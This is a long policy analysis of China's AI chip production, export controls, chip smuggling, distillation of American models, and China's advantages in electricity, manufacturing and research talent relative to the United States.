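Phone chips are much easier to stack than AI chips. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of all randomly matched pairs will have two good dies. For 800-square-millimetre AI dies with the same number of defects per square millimetre, fewer than 2 percent of pairs would. Huawei could test dies before joining them, but it would still have to throw away most of the AI dies. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking makes it harder to cool.

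China has some advantages here. Its companies have decades of experience in packaging chips, and they can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 45 percent of its revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. But American controls cover more of the equipment needed for three or more layers.

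The first folded Ascend isn't due until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack processors in its Feynman chips in 2028, using layers made with TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Stacking could stop Huawei from falling further behind, but it's unlikely to put Huawei ahead, because Nvidia can stack denser layers.

### Lower estimates from the Council on Foreign Relations

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecasts lower production by Huawei than Epoch AI does. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and its computing output is less than 3 percent of Nvidia's at first and 1 percent by 2027. In his high case, Huawei makes twice as many chips, and its computing output is 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

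McGuire meant the high case to be extreme. Its figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 was twice the highest public estimate and four times the US Commerce Department's. Epoch AI later also estimated 800,000 for 2025, and its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases. Outsiders seem to have underestimated how many chips Huawei could assemble.

The two estimates of how many chips China could make itself may not have been too low. McGuire says that TSMC illicitly produced nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs if all of them worked. Much of Huawei's 2025 output probably combined these dies with foreign memory. Huawei's production after the stockpile runs out will be a better test of both estimates.

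McGuire and Epoch AI agree that Huawei's output will probably fall relative to Nvidia's. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both compare the companies' published roadmaps and use SemiAnalysis's work on the memory shortage.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

On September 17, 2026 Huawei said it would release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. It plans to follow them with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei also admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

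Huawei (2026) rates a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s at 8 quintillion operations a second. That is about 2 quadrillion per chip, twice as many as the 950 and about the same as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. McGuire and Epoch AI had both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's best chip will be about nine times as powerful.

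The earlier launch will do less for total output, because each 960 also needs more memory. The 4,096-chip system has up to a petabyte of HBM (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*), or about 250 gigabytes per chip, compared with 96 or 144 for the 950DT. The 960 therefore gets about 8 trillion operations a second from each gigabyte, while the 950DT gets about 10 trillion in the 96-gigabyte version and 7 trillion in the 144-gigabyte version. As long as HBM is the main limit, Huawei can make fewer 960s than 950s, and total compute will be about the same.

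The 960 systems are due in the third and fourth quarters of 2027, according to 董. Huawei says that new optical links will save more than 550 kilowatts in each 4,096-chip system, or about 134 watts per chip, and double the time the system runs without a fault. If so, the links would help with two of the main problems of connecting thousands of weaker chips, but they won't give SMIC a denser process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a July teardown of a phone chip made on N+3. The chip had more transistors in the same space but was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals.

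### How many chips a frontier model takes

China could train one very good model without matching Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-5 would have required about 22,000 H100s for 85 days. Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to 40 times as many H100s. A Chinese developer with a small share of that production could train a model on the same scale if the software worked well enough. The chip shortage does more harm to developers' other work, such as testing new methods and serving customers.

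That could change if training keeps needing more compute. McGuire says the compute needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continued from GPT-5's release in 2025, a run in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s for 85 days, more than Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM alone. A developer could train for longer or combine several years' worth of chips, but it would be competing with other Chinese companies for them. American chips, whether bought, rented or smuggled, would then be even more valuable to China.

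## How far Chinese models depend on American chips and model outputs

Chinese developers still do much of their training on Nvidia chips, and some also train on the outputs of American models. If these inputs keep them close to the frontier, Washington can widen the gap by cutting off access. Cutting off access will have much less effect if they stay close mainly because they are good at building models.

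tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities along these lines. They count domestic chips, talent and data as homegrown. Under American inputs they list smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, but since November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies have been restricting several of them at once.

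### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's estimate amounts to about a million H100-equivalents. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025) gives experts' estimate of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that sellers moved $1 billion of controlled chips into China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 130,000 chips a year, which fits the Times' figure better than the estimate of a million. But the estimate of a million is more recent, and smuggling may have grown.

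The shipments that investigators have traced are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough for about 450 chips. C4ADS thinks this is almost certainly an undercount, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Yang (2026) cites records showing that Chinese universities blacklisted by the US government bought Nvidia chips. Smuggling clearly happens, but every large estimate of it relies on inference.

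### The Megaspeed case

The most important case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* traces it to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

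By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. More than half were Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. If each Blackwell chip was as powerful as a B200 and each of the others as powerful as an H100, the imports would equal more than 220,000 H100s, about a quarter of the H100-equivalents Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

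Investigators suspect smuggling mainly because Megaspeed imported more chips than its data centres appeared to be using. American officials found some still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to the letter from Senator Cotton's office. Someone may have planned to send them on to China, or installation may just have been slow. Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Those chips were in China, but they did not necessarily come from Megaspeed.

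In December 2026 Reuters reported that Megaspeed's internal records list $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. The total mixes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not the value of chips that went to China. The records also include about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

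A Singapore unit of Alibaba appears often in the Megaspeed records. According to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026), it put down $3.6 billion in deposits and agreed to take computing capacity on Blackwell chips through 2028. A multi-year agreement for capacity looks more like renting than smuggling, so much of Megaspeed's business may have been legal, even if some of its chips went missing.

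The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 federal agents inspected the company's office and Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about servers, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

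The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. The administration announced tougher chip rules within days.

### Renting chips abroad

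Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restated this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips, install them in a data centre and rent them to a Chinese developer to use over the internet. The New York Times called this a legal grey area and said such data centres had fuelled China's gains in AI.

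There is no good public estimate of how many chips Chinese companies rent this way, but the market's reaction to the new rules suggests the number is large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7 percent fall could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if large customers were leaving. At the lower price, the Alibaba unit's $3.6 billion would rent about 57,000 B300s for a year.

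The official text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Its main licence requirements are:

| Who needs a licence | Where | From when |
|---|---|---|
| anyone supplying advanced chips who knows that they will go to a data centre giving Chinese companies significant computing power | any country | November 19, 2026 |
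| data centres that already gave Chinese companies that much computing power before the rule | any country | within 90 days, by February 17, 2027 |
| anyone supplying advanced chips to other companies than American ones | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | November 19, 2026 |

The first two requirements also cover customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that buys chips for another purpose and later starts renting to Chinese companies also needs a licence.

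"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its rated speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Training Kimi K2.5 on 760 H100s would take more than seven months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing it took, and training a model on the scale of GPT-5 would take almost seven years.

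A Chinese company could try to get round the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. This is hard for training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. It is easier for serving customers, because each site can run its own copy of a finished model. The rule will therefore probably hurt training more than serving.

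The rule has other gaps. It exempts chips that run commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. The same chips can train language models, so officials will have to find out what companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba are running on them. Officials will also judge applications from data centres serving Chinese companies case by case, so a lenient administration could approve many of them. The Commerce Department has to enforce the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). After Bessent's accusations, that looks like a sign of distrust between the departments.

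### Legal sales, and Beijing's limits

Chinese companies could also have bought many more Nvidia chips legally if both governments had allowed it at the same time. In April 2025 the Trump administration effectively banned sales of the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia had designed for China, by requiring a licence. It reversed this in July, but by then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

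In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026 by having officials review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States from Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

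Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but Beijing's import limits are a likely one. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports.

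An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. That count may be too high. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported selling to China that quarter, though Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the sales. Even 200,000 would be a large addition for Chinese developers, but Beijing is keeping the chips from them to protect domestic chipmakers.

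### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The answers are especially useful if they show each step of the work, as when a model fixes a program by running it, reading the error and trying again. The developer can also use the stronger model to judge which of two answers is better.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model gives the clearest measurement of how much a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. When they trained it by rewarding correct answers, it solved 47 percent of the problems in a school mathematics competition. When they instead trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, it solved 72.6 percent, at much lower cost. The Qwen model was far smaller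 than R1, so a large Chinese model would probably gain less from an American model's outputs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's total is more than four times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, while DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of that number. If these figures are right, distillation from Claude could have helped Moonshot a good deal but is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's success. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges from accounts it caught, and Chinese companies may have used other American models as well.

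The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, concluding in a joint report from November that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. The report also says that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and that blocking suspicious accounts won't stop those sales. The committee wants Congress to penalise distillation and support American open-weight models, so it has some reason to emphasise copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer make a more careful claim, that distillation deserves the most attention of any American input because its influence is plausibly large and American companies can do something about it.

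Distillation also has limits as an explanation. It can teach a model to behave like a stronger one, but a developer still needs a good base model and has to work out for itself how to train that model on thousands of chips. Chinese models trail American ones by about three months on public tests and six months on private ones. Distillation may explain part of that difference, since a developer can collect American models' answers to the kinds of questions that well-known tests ask. But a developer can get the same result by training its model for those tests without American help.

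### The first delays

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next main model, GLM-5.5. One of Reuters' sources on the delay blamed it partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. The new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, could also be delayed until 2027, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026).

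Researchers at DeepSeek reportedly put the gap with American models at three to six months and think it could grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

If Moonshot's forecast is right, that would be enough to produce a lag of this size. If each of a company's models is three months behind the frontier when it comes out, the lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. It averages six months if releases are six months apart and nine months if they are a year apart, even though each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime, which would keep the national lag smaller, but a company short of chips would probably also start each cycle further behind.

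These reports come from anonymous sources, and Chinese developers who want Beijing to release the H200s have a reason to sound worried. The reports are also better evidence about distillation than about chips, because GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule took effect and the damage from the rule is still a forecast.

### What Chinese developers have contributed themselves

Chinese companies have also made advances of their own and published enough detail for others to check and use them. One of the most important is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024.

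When a language model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer of the network. In a long conversation, this store can take up more memory than anything except the model itself. DeepSeek's method instead stores one short, compressed set of numbers from which the model can recover what it needs. DeepSeek's V2 model stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with the 32,768 that standard attention would need in a model of the same shape.

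DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93.3 percent less of this memory than its previous large model, could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast, and cost 42.5 percent less to train. The new kind of attention accounted for only part of the memory reduction. V2 stored about 82 percent fewer numbers than the previous model, which already used a simpler way of saving memory. The rest of the reduction came from storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16. The lower training cost came largely from V2's mixture-of-experts design, which used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. Researchers at Google had done much of the early work on that approach.

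Even so, the advance is especially valuable to China, because high-bandwidth memory is what Chinese chipmakers lack most. Moonshot adopted the same kind of attention for Kimi K2.

Muon has a more mixed origin. Moonshot's founder credits this training method with doubling what the company's models learn from a given amount of text. Training repeatedly adjusts large tables of parameters. The usual method, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, and a few strong patterns tend to dominate the result. Muon treats the table as a whole. It takes the adjustment *M* = *UΣV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* hold the directions of change and *Σ* holds their strengths, and replaces it with approximately *UV*ᵀ. This gives every direction the same strength, so the model also learns from rarer patterns.

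Keller Jordan, an American researcher, introduced the optimizer Muon in 2024 and tested it on small models. Moonshot adapted it to large ones, and reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about 52 percent as much computing as AdamW to reach the same result. If leading developers' compute grows four- to tenfold a year, that saving equals three to six months of growth for a company whose rivals don't have it. American companies could read Moonshot's paper too, so the advantage probably didn't last.

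The Business Times reports that in November 2026, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to the newspaper, Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, Chinese developers will have found another way to use less memory as chips become harder to get.

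Chinese developers are thus close in large part because of their own skill, but they have mostly used it on American chips. DeepSeek trained V2 on Nvidia hardware, and went back to Nvidia when it couldn't train R2 on Huawei's. Chinese developers seem to depend more on American chips than on distillation, though much less is public about distillation.

### What to watch in 2027

The restrictions will take effect at different times, which should help to separate their effects. Safeguards against distillation are already slowing at least one company. Data centres can keep renting chips to Chinese companies without a licence until February 17, and much of the training for models released in the first half of 2027 will be finished by then. If the lag on private tests grows from about six months to eight or nine by the summer, the safeguards are the more likely cause, whereas growth that comes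 only later in the year would more likely be due to the chip restrictions.

Which abilities suffer can also help show whether Chinese models are held back by a loss of distillation or a shortage of chips. A program can check a mathematical proof or run a piece of code, so developers can train those skills by trial and error without a stronger model to imitate. It is harder to check automatically whether a model has written a good report or handled a long office task well. Losing distillation should therefore hurt report writing and office work more than math and coding. A shortage of chips should hurt all of these, and also lead to smaller models and longer waits between releases.

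If Chinese models still lag by six months or less on private tests at the end of 2027, and the restrictions have worked, their developers are probably close to the frontier through their own strength. Continued smuggling, generous licensing or a decision by Beijing to let in the H200s from Hong Kong would each undermine that conclusion. A model trained from scratch on Huawei's chips that came within six months of the frontier on private tests would be much stronger evidence, because its developer would have managed without American chips, the American input that has been hardest to replace.

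## What China's factories, electricity, engineers and adoption are worth

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, has about five times as many factory robots and trains more AI researchers. These strengths help it build better models only if they ease what is holding its developers back, which for now is mainly a shortage of chips. Its engineers do the most to make up for that shortage. Its electricity helps surprisingly little now, but would help far more if China had more chips to power.

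### Plenty of power

In 2023 China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity, almost a third of the world's total, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that Chinese consumption grew 8 percent a year over two decades in which American demand barely rose. American utilities therefore had little practice at expanding when data centres began to need more power.

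China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and will add more than 3,400 over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race*. Chan says about 80 percent of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which usually produce well below their rated capacity. At 20 percent of capacity, that year's new solar and wind would supply an average of about 87 gigawatts. The Daily Star cites a forecast that all of China's data centres will use 479 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 55 gigawatts.

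Data centres can also start up sooner in China. *Multiscale grid intelligence to fight artificial intelligence data center grid defection* reports that a new one in the United States or Europe can wait more than five years for a grid connection. Huawei began clearing land for a campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and its first AI building was running 20 months later. This comparison overstates China's advantage, because it sets one finished Chinese site against the longest American waits, and some American companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

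China's grid has problems too. In Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?*, Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says that most Chinese data centres are still in or near the big eastern cities, where power is tight and local governments restrict new ones. Provinces mostly run their own power systems, which makes it harder to bring in electricity from the windy, sunny west. Beijing has a programme to move computing west instead, but The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026) argues that the programme led local governments to compete to build and left much of the new capacity underused.

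### What the Horinger site shows

The best public evidence on how much computing China gets from its power comes from Cottier and Bye's study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they counted and measured the cooling units on each building in satellite images to estimate how much computing equipment the units could cool. They excluded one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips, and found that the other four buildings could support 286 megawatts of equipment. Coloured traces from moving fans in one image and water vapour over a cooling tower in another helped show which buildings were running.

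Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. On that basis, they estimated that the three running buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, those chips would have as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

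Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the site's growth:

| Date | AI buildings running | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projection) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Epoch AI expects the fifth building to use the 950DT chip, which has less rated computing power than the 910C, so the building would raise the site's electrical power by 63 percent but its computing power by only 36 percent.

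Epoch AI couldn't see the chips in the satellite images, so the images can't prove that a chip shortage keeps Horinger small. Huawei's sales are better evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, they would have about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. In Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, they would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, a tiny amount for a country that added 543 gigawatts of capacity in a year.

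The figures for the whole of Inner Mongolia support the same conclusion. *China's Data Center Boom* (China Money Network, 2026) reports plans for nearly 90 data centres in the city of Ulanqab, with none of the public opposition that American projects face. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (People's Daily Online, 2026) says the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, reaching 363,000 petaflops by August 2026. If that figure uses the same numerical precision as the H100's usual rating, it equals about 367,000 H100s, or a third of Colossus 2.

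### Cheap power is worth less than available power

Low cost is the less important part of China's advantage in electricity. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told China Daily (2026) that Beijing was using low-cost electricity as a strategic asset in the AI competition. But at 6 US cents a kilowatt-hour, running Horinger's computing equipment for a year would cost about $90 million. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, so even free electricity would save Huawei less than 1.5 percent of the capital cost each year.

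Plentiful electricity lets Huawei use inefficient chips, but it can't make up for having too few of them. A CloudMatrix system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's standard rack of B200s, according to Tom's Hardware. It has about 1.7 times the rack's computing power, but it needs 384 chips to Nvidia's 72.

A large supply of chips could make China's electricity much more valuable. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, running them would take less than a gigawatt, which China could probably supply quickly. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that energy was the input on which the United States was "least competitive."

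The other is an American power shortage bad enough to leave chips idle. Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centres would fall 44 gigawatts short between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star. With cooling included, that much power could run roughly 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents in B200 racks, about twice what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. If American chips sat idle, China's lag could shrink without China making any more chips. So far American companies have kept building larger sites anyway, so the shortage is more a risk to the American lead than an explanation of past events.

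### Why factories help with robots more than chips

A robot contains motors, gears, batteries, cameras and sensors. In China's manufacturing regions, a designer can usually find several nearby companies that make each of these parts and compete on price. Chan points out that robots share much of their supply chain with electric cars and smartphones. A parts maker can therefore spread the cost of its machines over millions of cars and phones, so even a robot company with small orders gets low prices.

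Being close to suppliers also speeds up design. Suppose a robot needs 20 rounds of changes before it works well. If each new part takes one week to arrive from a local workshop and four weeks from abroad, the design takes 20 weeks with local parts and 80 with imported ones. The same advantages helped DJI dominate drones, and they apply to the circuit boards, power supplies and cooling equipment in AI servers.

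China's electricity supply also makes it easier to connect chips with optical links. Copper cables carry fast signals only a short distance, so Nvidia packs its chips tightly into one rack. Optical links reach much farther but use more power. SemiAnalysis argues that a company with abundant power can sensibly spread its chips out and join them optically, as Huawei did in CloudMatrix.

China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS. China has far more factory workers, so the difference per worker is smaller. Many of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement and need little AI, whereas "embodied AI" means machines that make their own decisions in the physical world and learn from the results.

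Chinese companies are also ahead in making humanoid robots. Unitree built more than 5,000 in 2025, according to Chan. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, says that several competitors have passed 1,000 units and that manufacturers such as BYD and the battery maker CATL have signed contracts for humanoids (*Q&A with Hao Chen*, Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia). But many humanoids can do only narrow tasks. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) give the example of sitting at a reception desk and waving at visitors.

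Chen says the robots' hands are still clumsy, and that their AI models are an even bigger problem. Most were trained on text, while a factory robot has to judge distances and predict how objects will move. American companies are strong in this area. Chan names Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind as leaders in models for robots, and Waymo and Tesla in self-driving. He thinks they may struggle to match Chinese companies in production, but production isn't what holds humanoids back now. If someone solves the software problems, China will probably be able to make the robots faster and more cheaply than anyone else.

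A dense supplier network helps less with leading-edge chips, because it helps most when many companies can make each part. A robot maker that can't get the best motor can use a heavier one, but SMIC has no such substitute for an EUV machine, however many other suppliers it has nearby. Chipmakers also learn more slowly. Epoch AI puts the time from memory wafer to finished AI chip at five months, so a company gets only two or three successive tries a year, though it can run several experiments at once.

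Supplier networks have begun to reach into chipmaking. Chan reports that SMIC is testing China's first immersion lithography machine, made by a company linked to Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier. But the machine uses deep ultraviolet light, so it would replace machines SMIC already has rather than let SMIC print finer patterns.

### Engineers

China trains more of the world's top AI researchers than any other country, but more of them work in the United States. Both findings come from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Ostrovsky reports that the share of these researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Those figures are four years old, so the balance may have changed.

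DeepSeek shows that a Chinese company no longer needs people with foreign experience to do excellent work. A Stanford analysis cited by Ostrovsky found that more than half of the researchers behind its R1 model had never left China to study or work. American policy may keep more Chinese researchers at home. In 2018 the first Trump administration began a programme to find Chinese spies in American research, and employers now face a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University calls Trump "a godsend for the Chinese ecosystem" in Packer and Huang's *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* (2025).

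China may also train more people than a market would. The education ministry decides which courses public universities offer, and it has put a lot of money into AI. Futao Huang of Hiroshima University warns that many universities have taken on more AI students without hiring enough teachers or buying enough equipment. He adds that many skilled researchers who no longer go to America choose Europe or Singapore.

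Chinese developers seem to be shorter of advanced chips than of researchers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Good engineers get more out of scarce chips, but additional engineers would have to share the same chips.

### Kyle Chan's several races

Chan thinks it is a mistake to ask who is ahead in AI as if there were only one race. He told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to human-level general AI. But Chinese companies and officials are putting more effort into efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products, partly because they can't get enough chips or money to compete on scale.

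Of these, efficiency does the most to ease the chip shortage, and DeepSeek's sparse attention is a good example. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion comparisons. Sparse attention compares each new token with only a selection of earlier ones. If that selection were limited to 2,000 tokens, to take an illustrative number, the same text would need about 200 million comparisons, plus some work to choose the tokens. The saving grows with the length of the text. Z.ai has adopted the method too.

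Chinese companies also store parameters in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. Storing Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 would take the memory of 11 Ascend 910Cs instead of 22. Moonshot designed an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to work this way from the start. Chan notes that very low precision can make models worse, and that American developers are also pursuing it.

Adoption can make the chip shortage worse. Serving customers uses chips that a company's researchers could have used, and in January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team was using most of its compute to serve customers. Revenue from those customers can pay for more chips, but only if the company is able to buy them.

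### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, goes further than Chan. He argues that a country's long-run power depends less on inventing technologies than on diffusion, their spread through the economy. This applies especially to general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity was one, and Ding thinks AI is another.

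Ding draws his evidence from earlier industrial revolutions. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 mainly because it adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry, and that dominance of new fields such as chemicals mattered less. In an interview reposted in Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026), he adds that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States had spread it most widely by 1970. Even in America, electricity didn't raise productivity until about four decades after the first dynamo. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, also by Ding, describes the AI contest as a marathon of this kind.

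If Ding is right, a lag of three or six months hardly matters. A country could use slightly older models throughout a 40-year transition and still gain most of the benefit. The lag matters much more if the best models soon do much of the work of building their successors. Ding's theory is about economic growth, and he told the Senate in 2023 that it applied less to military power and control of supply chains, where being first with an invention may count for more.

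Ding thinks China is bad at adopting new technology, although its government talks constantly about adoption. Mobile payments and high-speed rail spread quickly, but he considers them exceptions. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, more than twice the rate in China. A 2020 survey found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business.

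Ding gives several reasons. State-owned companies worry about putting their data in the cloud, and censorship makes it harder to release chatbots and to use foreign services. China trains more of the elite researchers than the United States, but by his count it has less than half as many people able to work with AI. Chinese universities and companies also publish fewer papers together.

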